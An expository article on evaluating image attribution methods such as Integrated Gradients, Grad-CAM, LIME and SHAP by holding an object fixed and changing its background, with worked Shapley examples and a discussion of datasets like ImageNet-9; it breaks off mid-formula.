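# Testing Attribution Explanations by Keeping the Object Fixed and Changing Its Context

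## Attribution maps and why they need testing

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The scores for one input form an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map. For images, the parts are pixels or small patches, and the map usually appears as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use these maps to find faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led the model to its diagnosis.

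Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a dog on grass as "dog". We cut the dog out, paste it onto a picture of a beach and run the classifier again. The label stays the same, but the attribution heatmap changes. It highlights the dog's head and much of the lawn in the first picture, but only the head in the second. The dog's pixels are identical in both, so what could the difference mean?

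The classifier may have learned to associate dogs with lawns, in which case the grass raised its score for "dog", the sand did not, and the heatmaps are correct. Or the background may have had no effect on the score in either image, and the heat on the lawn is an artefact of the attribution method. A reader cannot tell these cases apart from the heatmaps alone. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, illustrates the same problem with a bird classifier. The model may be sound or flawed and the explanation may be right or wrong, and a person who judges by the look of the heatmap reaches the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations.

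### How the main methods compute a map

The simplest method is the plain gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a particular image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score S with respect to the pixels. The importance of pixel i is therefore |∂S/∂xᵢ|, and a high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

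Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's own value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets this as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the pixel were zero. Both methods go wrong where the function is flat. Take the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both methods give the network's only input no credit.

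Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who give that example, designed Integrated Gradients to avoid the problem. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input x, collects the gradients along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

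IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline, a property called completeness. In the one-input example, the method correctly gives x a score of 1. But a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline regardless of how the model uses it, so a black dog could nearly vanish from the map.

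Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* to get sharper pictures of what activates a unit deep inside a network. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU unit whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also blocks it wherever the returning signal is negative, which removes everything that would lower the activation of the unit being studied. The pictures are crisp, but Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a true gradient.

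Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of on the pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of small grids, Aᵏ, each recording where in the image some learned feature occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight αₖ per grid, add up the weighted grids and set negative totals to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

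The last step keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. In the VGG network the grid has 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the full picture. The map is therefore coarse, and a cell at the dog's edge covers both fur and grass. The map also depends on the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM for "cat" highlighted only the cat, whereas Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map for both animals.

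LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. They grey out random selections of patches and record the model's output f(z) for each altered picture z. Then they fit a linear model g that predicts those outputs from z′, the list of patches still present, by minimising

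Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the weight π(z) is larger for pictures closer to the original. A cap on the number of patches keeps the explanation short, and the coefficients of g are the attribution scores.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out, the players are the input features. The features join one at a time, each earns the change in expected output that its arrival brings, and the method averages over every possible order of arrival. Two features allow only two orders, so feature 1 receives

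φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

where v is the model's expected output when it has only the features in the brackets. Let the two features be the dog and the grass, with invented values v(none) = 0.1, v(dog) = 0.6, v(grass) = 0.2 and v(dog, grass) = 0.9. The dog gets ½(0.5) + ½(0.7) = 0.6 and the grass gets ½(0.1) + ½(0.3) = 0.2. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. An image with thousands of pixels has far too many orders to go through, so practical versions estimate the values from a sample.

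These methods can give different results even when none of them contains an error. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which sets the minimum, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. A single method can also give different results when the baseline changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply Integrated Gradients to the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also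 cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Why there is normally no correct map

Researchers usually can't test an attribution method by counting the errors in its maps, because nobody knows the correct map for each prediction. A person can outline the dog in an image, but the model may have used something else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that people who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by building models and datasets for which they know in advance which features matter.

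Sundararajan and colleagues considered evaluating Integrated Gradients by the share of the map that falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. But in their picture of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, the map put some of its score on the leaf, which may well have helped the network, so a correct map could score poorly on this measure. Another candidate was to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the output falls. But altered pictures can look like nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They found that every empirical check they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead. Nine years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, still treats the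 validation of explanations as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, and the results vary with the task and the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting a map just because it looks sensible. They distinguish faithfulness, which is whether a map shows what the model relied on, from plausibility, which is whether people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

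To show how much the two can differ, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. When the classifier is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the classifier is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon do better with the system than without it, because they learn to distrust predictions with odd-looking explanations. The system would therefore do well in a user study, even though the highlights have no connection with how the classifier reached its answer. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

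A heatmap can also look implausible and still be faithful, as in a well-known example similar to the dog on grass. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a likely feature rose from 12 to 25. A heatmap of snow would seem implausible to anyone who expects a wolf detector to rely on the wolf. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 photographs is evidence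 that the heatmap was faithful here, which the heatmap alone could not show.

Even a faithful attribution map is incomplete. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) argues that these maps show which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which features it detects there. A map that highlights a dog's head, for example, is compatible with a model that recognises ears and with one that recognises fur texture. In user studies, Fel found that the maps were enough to expose biases in simple settings but were of little use in complicated ones.

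### The consistency test

The opening example contains the parts of a test that doesn't require anyone to draw a correct map by hand. The target object is the part of the input that the test keeps unchanged, here the dog. The context is everything else in the input, here the grass or sand, the sky, and perhaps a person holding the lead. A changed-context pair is two inputs with the same target object and different contexts.

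A consistency test computes attribution maps for two inputs that show the same object in different contexts, then compares the maps with what a correct method should show. The method fails if the maps differ by more or less than the model's use of the context requires.

A consistent method can therefore give the same object different scores in different contexts. In the invented Shapley example, suppose the dog is moved to the beach and sand has no effect on the classifier's output, so that v(sand) = 0.1 and v(dog, sand) = 0.6. The dog's Shapley value is now ½(0.5) + ½(0.5) = 0.5, down from 0.6 on grass. The dog's pixels are unchanged, but this classifier responds more strongly to a dog when there is grass around it, and a method that gave the dog the same score in both images would have hidden that. What the maps should show therefore depends on context reliance, meaning how far the model's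 output depends on the context. Testers have to measure context reliance on the model itself, for instance by recording that the output dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 when sand replaced the grass, because inferring it from the maps would assume that the maps are accurate, which is what the test is meant to check.

An unreliable attribution method can make the test result misleading in two ways. A false pass is a result of "consistent" for a map that is not faithful. For example, a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would produce a false pass for any dog in the middle of the frame, provided the classifier ignored the background. A false alarm is a result of "inconsistent" that people attribute to the wrong cause, as when they conclude that the classifier relies on grass although the heat on the grass is an error of the attribution method.

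The literature has no single name for this test. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups, and none of the group names refers to keeping an object and changing its surroundings. Searching for "consistency" doesn't help, because the word already has other meanings. In that review it means that a method gives stable results over repeated runs. Lundberg and Lee use it to mean that if a feature's contribution grows or stays the same from one model to another, its score should not fall. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, consistency is the assumption that the outcome observed in a person who took a treatment equals the outcome that person would have under that treatment.

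The closest idea to this test is a rule that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the earlier work. Under this rule, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. A model may well give the same output for a dog on grass and the same dog on sand, but whether these count as similar inputs depends on how the model uses the background.

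## The reasoning behind the test

The simplest consistency test expects the target object to keep its scores when only the background changes. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The object is the same in both inputs.
2. The model's output is the same for both inputs.
3. The model therefore relied on the object to the same degree in both.
4. A faithful map shows how much the model relied on each part of the input.

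If all of them hold, the object's scores should match, and a method that gives different scores is not faithful.

The main problem is inferring equal reliance from equal outputs. The rule that Jacovi and Goldberg found in earlier work depends on this inference, which they call the Prediction Assumption. It says that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They leave whether this is true to later work, and note that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One pair with mismatched maps is enough for a disproof, while a proof would require a very large number of pairs. But the disproof depends on the assumption, which fails even for some models with two inputs.

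### The same object and the same output

A tester can make the object identical in both images by copying it pixel for pixel, but a neural network doesn't process those pixels in isolation. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring values, so what the network computes at the dog's outline depends partly on the grass or sand beside it. Deeper layers carry that influence further into the dog.

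In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues use a toy problem to show how much can change inside a network while its answer stays the same. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points, then moved some test points slightly. The network put all the moved points in the same class as the originals. But for some of them, the hidden-layer values were far from those of the original point and close to those of the other class.

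"The same output" can mean the same class or the same number. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compare maps only when the top predicted class stays the same, because a map explains one particular prediction. They acknowledge that the model's confidence can still shift a lot within a class. This matters because attribution methods work from the class's score or probability, and both can change while the label stays the same. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, give the example of a sentence about loving classical music. After a small change to the input, the label is still "positive", but the probability is different and the explanation ranks the word "love" third instead of first.

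A matching label is especially weak evidence when there are few possible labels. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that a two-class model that reasoned at random would give the same label to half of all pairs. The examples below therefore require the output to be exactly the same number, not just the same label.

### Equal outputs do not imply equal reliance

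A toy model takes two inputs, o for the evidence from the object and c for the evidence from the context. Each is 0 when that part is absent. The model outputs max(o, c), the larger of the two. A cow detector would behave like this if either the shape of a cow or a green pasture were enough to trigger it.

For these two inputs, the object's Shapley value is

φₒ = ½[f(o, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½[f(o, c) − f(0, c)]

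For a cow on a bare background, o = 1 and c = 0, so the object's value is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1. For a cow in a pasture, o = 1 and c = 1, so the value is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. The object's score halves even though the object is the same and the output is 1 in both cases.

The calculation is exact, and the drop in score reflects a real difference. Deleting the cow from the bare background lowers the output from 1 to 0. Deleting it from the pasture leaves the output at 1, because the pasture alone is enough. A test that requires equal scores would wrongly fault an exact method as "inconsistent".

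Other ways of combining the two inputs give different results:

| Model | Output at o = 1, c = 0 | Object's score | Output at o = 1, c = 1 | Object's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(o, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| o + c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| o × c | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

When the model adds its inputs, the object's score is always o. A new background changes the output and the context's score but not the object's, so it is right to require equal object scores even when the outputs differ. Heatmaps suit this kind of model best. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers who use heatmaps as explanations assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is true of a sum but not of a maximum or a product.

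When the model multiplies its inputs, the object contributes nothing without the context, and its score is always half the output. The object's score therefore depends on the context. It can differ between two inputs with the same class, but not between two with exactly the same output. Suppose the object's value is fixed at 1 and the model classifies an input as "cow" whenever the product exceeds ½. Contexts of c = 1 and c = 2 both give "cow", but the object's score rises from ½ to 1.

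The formula also shows what the original argument is missing. Take the same object in two contexts, c and c′, and suppose the outputs are equal, so that f(o, c) = f(o, c′). Subtracting one Shapley value from the other leaves

φₒ(c) − φₒ(c′) = ½[f(0, c′) − f(0, c)]

The object gets the same score on both backgrounds if and only if the model gives the same output for the two backgrounds without the object. A tester can check this by running the model on the backgrounds alone. The maximum fails this check because it gives 1 for an empty pasture and 0 for a bare background. The product passes because it gives 0 for both.

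This result treats the object and the background as one unit each. A map with thousands of pixels involves many more combinations, and the tester also has to decide what to put where the object was. Sarpong and Commey describe two common definitions of a missing feature: one replaces it with reference values, and the other averages over the values that usually accompany the features still present. The two agree only when the features are statistically independent, and cows and pastures in photographs are not. Under the averaging definition, the value of the cow alone already includes the effect of the pasture that usually surrounds cows.

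### Should similar inputs get similar maps?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that they should. An explanation that is valid around an input ought to stay roughly constant near it. People may also want to use the explanation as a simple substitute for the model on nearby inputs, which works only if it doesn't jump from one input to the next. They measure the problem with

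L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where E(x) is the attribution map for x and the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. A large value means that a tiny change to the input can change the map a lot.

In one example, a classifier identified a bull mastiff in a photograph with a probability of 0.7308. After an almost invisible change to the image, the probability was 0.7307, but the plain-gradient map looked very different. Users who read the map as an account of which features of the dog the model used have good reason to worry. The gradient is an exact derivative, so the map accurately reflected a change in the slope of the model's function, but it was a poor guide to anything more stable than that slope.

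Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limit their argument to neighbouring inputs and see no reason to expect similar explanations for inputs that are far apart. Replacing the whole background of a photograph changes most of its pixels, which puts the pair well outside that neighbourhood, so the argument doesn't transfer directly to changed-context pairs.

Ju and colleagues reply that a map may change because the model's reasoning changed, even when people find the inputs nearly identical. They built a two-part sentiment classifier to see what a model relied on without using attribution maps. The first part picks about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the second predicts the sentiment from those words alone. The chosen words therefore show which information the prediction used.

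An automated attack then replaced words with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the same predicted label but led the model to pick different words. When the attack replaced 10% of the words, it found a version with no overlap in the picked words for 31.8% of the sentences, even though Ju and colleagues counted synonyms as the same word. When it replaced 20%, the share was 50.5%. A faithful map would have to change completely for these pairs, so it would fail a test that required similar maps.

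The attack searched for the least overlap it could find, so these percentages show how often such a pair exists but are weak evidence of how often one would occur by chance. A model that has to make an all-or-nothing choice of words may also be easier to disrupt than an ordinary classifier. Still, the experiment shows that similar meaning and an identical label do not guarantee similar reasoning.

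A comparison across models supports the same conclusion. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. Several did well, but their attribution maps generally agreed only weakly. The maps were usually stable when the researchers retrained the same architecture, which makes it less likely that the attribution methods caused the disagreement. A separate analysis of the predictions also showed that one family of networks had succeeded mainly by tracking image quality, so similar performance had come from different information.

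Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola anticipated this difficulty. They describe a classifier that uses both the object and background noise, where the noise matters for some images and not for others, and ask whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels. They say the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer debugging the model probably wants to see every influence on the output, including the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the thing being modelled needs the explanation to focus on features the model uses consistently, and may want it to be even more stable than the model. A consistency test that aims to establish faithfulness serves the developer's purpose, so it has to allow maps to change when the model's use of the background changes.

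One compromise is to compare the map's sensitivity with the model's. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) treats a map that is much more sensitive than the model as undesirable, and proves that the difference in sensitivity sets a lower limit on the map's worst-case error under small perturbations. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove that if a model's output changes smoothly from input to input, several methods, including SHAP, give similar explanations for similar inputs. An unstable map may therefore result from an unstable model.

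Agarwal and colleagues turn the comparison into a score by dividing the relative change in the map by the change in the model's behaviour, measured either at the output or in the hidden layers. The cow detector outputs 1 in both contexts, so the change in output is zero. Dividing by zero, or by the small constant that replaces it, makes the exact Shapley value look extremely unstable. Measuring behaviour in the hidden layers could avoid this mistake if those layers change when the pasture appears. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this measure for such cases, where a model reaches the same label through different internal computations.

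Tang and colleagues tried to determine whether the model or the method causes unstable explanations. They kept the text fixed and added noise to the model's output probabilities, which removed the model's sensitivity to its input from the experiment. The word rankings from LIME and two Shapley estimators barely changed. Noise in the numerical representation of the words did disrupt the rankings, so Tang and colleagues concluded that the model was the more likely source.

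The result may be weaker than it looks, because the noise in the formula depends on the class but not on the altered text. If LIME received the same noise for every altered copy of a sentence, all the probabilities it fits would shift and scale together, and a linear fit would normally keep its ranking whether the method was good or bad.

### Reliance has more than one meaning

If the model's reasoning is fully known, a faithful map should show how much the model relied on the object, but methods measure reliance differently. In the earlier cow detector example, if the pasture is made slightly less convincing than the cow, so that o = 1 and c = 0.9, the output is still 1, as it was on the bare background.

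Integrated Gradients raises both inputs from zero together. The cow's input is the larger of the two throughout, so the cow gets a score of 1 on both backgrounds. Its Shapley value falls from 1 to ½(1) + ½(0.1) = 0.55. A third method, leave-one-out, scores each part by how far the output falls without it. The cow's score under this method drops from 1 to 0.1, because the pasture alone still gives an output of 0.9.

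Integrated Gradients passes a test that requires equal scores and the other two methods fail it, but none of the three is wrong. Leave-one-out measures how much the model's output changes when the cow is removed and the pasture stays. The Shapley value averages the cow's effect with the pasture and without it. A tester therefore has to define "reliance" before deciding what the map should look like, or the test may reward one definition over another.

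### A map that never changes passes

The test can fail an exact method and pass a useless one. For example, a method that returns the same map for every input and every model provides no information about the model, but it passes any test that only requires maps to stay the same, because the object's scores never change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) points out that a method that gives each of P features the score 1/P is perfectly stable and satisfies any set of requirements that leaves out faithfulness. The paper also proves a limit for features that carry the same information, where equally good models may rely on either one. If a method ranks two such features the same way for all those models, its ranking can match a model's own attributions at most half the time.

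Published stability scores have the same weakness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines the Explanation Reliability Index as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under small variations such as input noise. A constant map has Δ = 0 and gets the top score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues offer the index as a complement to measures of faithfulness.

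Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, instead measure whether a method that involves random sampling clearly separates the top features across repeated runs. A method that gave every feature the same score would do badly because it would produce only ties. Conti and colleagues prove that a faithful method whose randomness vanishes reaches the maximum score. But a maximum score doesn't show that a method is faithful, because a method that returned the same arbitrary ranking every time would also reach it.

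Real methods can benefit from a milder form of this insensitivity. When Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar applied distortions such as rotation and noise to ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.72 for stability and Integrated Gradients scored 0.46. They suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse 7-by-7 grid smooths out local changes before they can affect the ranking of the pixels. If so, some of its lead comes from low resolution. They also warn that a method that produced identical but incorrect maps would score highly on their benchmark.

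### Three expectations and what each requires

A tester can expect the attribution map to stay the same, to change, or to rank one region above another. Each expectation requires different knowledge about the model.

It is fair to expect the map to stay the same when the new background doesn't change how the model uses the object. To check this, a tester should compare the model's outputs across many backgrounds, both with and without the object. The cow detector shows why testing only with the object present is not enough. When o = 1, the detector outputs 1 for every context from 0 to 1, so it appears to ignore the background. Its dependence on the pasture appears only when the tester removes the cow. If the expectation covers the whole map and not just the object, the background's own contribution must also stay the same.

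When the map should change, the tester needs to know that the model uses the two contexts differently, and preferably the direction and size of the difference. For the cow detector, the object's Shapley value should fall from 1 to ½ when a full-strength pasture replaces the bare background. If any change counts as a pass, a method that assigns scores at random will pass. It is better to test both pairs where the map should change and pairs where it should stay the same, because a constant map fails on the first kind and a random map fails on the second. The exact amount of change is rarely known for ordinary networks, which is one reason researchers build models whose reliance on context is known.

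**One region should rank above another.** This expectation requires knowing only which region has more influence. For the wolf and husky classifier, a faithful map should rank the snow above the animal, even though nobody can say what the exact scores should be. Methods that define reliance differently can also produce the same ranking. For the cow in the slightly less convincing pasture, the scores for object and context are 1 and 0 under Integrated Gradients, 0.55 and 0.45 under the Shapley value, and 0.1 and 0 under leave-one-out, so all three methods rank the cow first.

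Comparing only the ranking loses detail. A narrow lead counts the same as a wide one, and the test can't predict an order when the pasture influences the model as much as the cow does. A method that always highlights the centre of the picture can still pass when it should fail. To catch this, the tester can show the same photograph to a second model that relies mainly on the background, for which the ranking should be reversed.

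## How a test is built and scored

Ordinary photographs rarely provide pairs in which only the context changes, because a dog photographed on a lawn and then on a beach will also differ in pose and lighting. Researchers therefore edit or synthesise the pairs, but every technique for doing so changes something besides the context.

### Cutting out the object and pasting it elsewhere

The most direct technique is to copy the object onto a new scene, using a mask that marks which pixels belong to it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates this process to train classifiers that ignore backgrounds. A detector finds the object, a generative model fills the hole it leaves, and the software pastes an object onto the completed scene. Without the filling step, the old object's outline would stay in the background and could reveal its class. The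 BAM dataset was also made by pasting objects from one collection onto scenes from another.

Pasting lets the tester hold the object's pixels, size and position constant. But the dog loses its shadow, its lighting may not match the new scene, and its outline often has an unnaturally hard edge. A classifier can react to any of these. If the mask is too large, the tester also pastes a rim of grass onto the beach, and any heat on that rim counts as heat on the dog. If the mask is too small, it may cut off the dog's ears or tail.

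Some testers use a plain background instead of a scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, places cut-out objects on black, white and 1/f noise. This noise is a random texture in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, as in natural photographs. Plain backgrounds remove almost all the evidence a scene could supply, but few of a classifier's training images look like them.

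The choice of filler can change how faithful an attribution method appears. In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) ran a related kind of test, replacing parts of an input in the order of their attribution scores and measuring how fast accuracy fell. When they filled the gaps in images with zeros or with values interpolated from the surroundings, Grad-CAM ranked as the most faithful method. When they used values from a copy of the image altered to mislead the model, a variant called SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranked first. They argue that zeros can make an input unnatural, while interpolation can leave useful information behind.

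### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a widely applicable set of such pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups the original categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. It includes several edited versions of every photograph:

| Version | Object | Background |
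|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out | From an image of the next class in the list |
| Only-FG | Cut out | Black |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged |

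Xiao and colleagues found the object's outline with GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a rough selection and separates object from background. They kept only photographs with a single labelled box. In the test set, they also removed by hand any cut-out that missed the object or included much of the old background.

The new scenes for the Mixed versions come from Only-BG-T. The software makes these images by finding the largest rectangular strip of background beside the object's box and repeating it across the hole. The result can look odd, but Xiao and colleagues avoided neural networks that fill in missing regions. Such a network might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect and draw one there, restoring the removed evidence.

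Mixed-Same controls for damage from editing. Like Mixed-Rand, it has rough edges and small traces of the original background, but its new background still suits the object's class. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. The difference attributed to the background's class is therefore the 6.0 percentage points between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, not the 19.9 points between the originals and Mixed-Rand. The other 13.9 points come from the editing and from losing the photograph's own background, which may have suited the object better than another background of the same class.

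A changed-context pair should be two pasted pictures, such as the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of one photograph. If the tester pairs an original with a pasted picture, only one of them has the hard edge left by pasting, and the attribution map may change because of that edge.

Mixed-Next gives each class a consistently misleading background, so a model that relies on the background should make predictable mistakes. Only-FG shows how the model handles the object alone, though against an unnatural black background. The versions without the object help to measure the background's own effect, but the size of the hole can reveal what the object was. A model trained on Only-FG, which has no backgrounds to learn from, still got about 23% of the background-only pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues attribute the excess to the size of the missing object.

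Each object needs more than one new background. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the model predict the background's class. A result from a single beach may therefore reflect that particular beach more than beaches in general.

### Grids, rendered scenes and generative editing

A tester can avoid cutting out the object by arranging whole photographs in a grid. One cell holds a photograph of a dog, for example, and the others hold photographs of other classes, which the tester replaces to change the context. The dog keeps its shadow and natural outline, and the cell's borders are exact. However, the whole cell stays fixed, including the grass around the dog, so the test cannot show whether the attribution map separates the dog from the grass.

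Grids also look unlike the single photographs on which most classifiers train, and the neighbours can interfere with the output. Classifiers usually turn raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If "dog" scores 5 and "cat" scores 1, the probability of "dog" is 0.98. Adding a cat picture that raises the "cat" score to 5 lowers it to 0.50, although the raw score for "dog" has not changed. A map for the raw score could rightly stay the same while a map for the probability changes. (Grids can also serve as a training signal.)

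In a rendered scene, a graphics program draws both the object and its surroundings from three-dimensional models. The program can supply an exact mask and shadows that fit the scene. But realistic light from a new scene also changes the object's colours and reflections. If the tester keeps the object's pixels fixed, the lighting mismatch returns. Rendered pictures may also differ from the photographs that the model learned from.

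A simpler synthetic design draws flat shapes over busy scenes. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of circle, square and triangle on pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class has the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background does not help predict the label. The classifiers' accuracy of about 99% on new scenes is therefore good evidence that they used the shapes. The background could still affect the score for a single picture. For example, a scene full of round objects could raise the score for "circle".

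Generative editing uses a model to paint a new scene around the object. The model can blend the edges and add plausible shadows, but it may also change the object. *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) describes object expansion, a fault in which the generator extends the object beyond its original outline. Its method reduced expansion by a factor of 3.6 on average compared with an earlier method. If the generator gives a dog a longer tail, the original mask counts the added part as context, and a map that highlights it would be penalized even though the result is reasonable.

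Other faults are harder to catch with a mask. *ObjectCompose* (2024), which uses generative models to test classifiers on new backgrounds, reports that a generated texture can camouflage the object, and it lists small objects as a limitation. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), an older filling network, given only a bird, invented backgrounds containing feathers and beaks. It did well at the opposite task of removing the bird and filling the hole from the scene, which its training had prepared it for.

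### Identical pixels inside the network

The network's architecture determines how many layers it takes for a new background to affect the internal values for the object. A unit's receptive field is the part of the picture that can influence its value. With 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, each layer widens the field by one pixel on every side. After ten layers the field measures 21 by 21 pixels, so a unit centred ten pixels inside the dog's outline can respond to the grass.

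Pooling speeds this up by merging neighbouring cells, so that each later filter covers a larger part of the image. Many classifiers also average each feature over the whole grid before the final decision, which combines cells from the dog with cells from the beach. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and mix information through attention, in which each patch takes a weighted combination of values from all the others. A patch in the middle of the dog can therefore respond to the background as early as the first layer.

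Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how changing an image's background affects a classifier's internal values. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water. They ran the classifier on pairs of images with the same bird and different backgrounds, and compared the values at each layer. In early layers, the differences were mostly in the background region. In deeper layers, a growing share of them appeared outside it, where the pixels had not changed.

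They then substituted the internal values of the background region from one run into the other run. In early layers, this undid much of the new background's effect on the prediction. It stopped working in later layers, typically 61% of the way through a ResNet-50 and 57% of the way through a vision transformer. By that depth, the background's influence no longer depended mainly on the values in its original location.

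This is a particular problem for Grad-CAM because it works on a late layer, where cells over the bird may already contain evidence from the water. A Grad-CAM map can highlight the bird because of that evidence, and the tester would then mistake evidence from the context for evidence from the object.

### Checking the model before the maps

For a single pair, the simplest measure of context reliance is the change in the raw score of the explained class. Wang and Lu keep only the pairs in which removing the background lowers this score by more than a set threshold. They point out that a background can matter a great deal without changing the predicted class.

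Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured reliance for whole models. They added random noise to the object alone and to the background alone, then compared the accuracies a_fg and a_bg. Their relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

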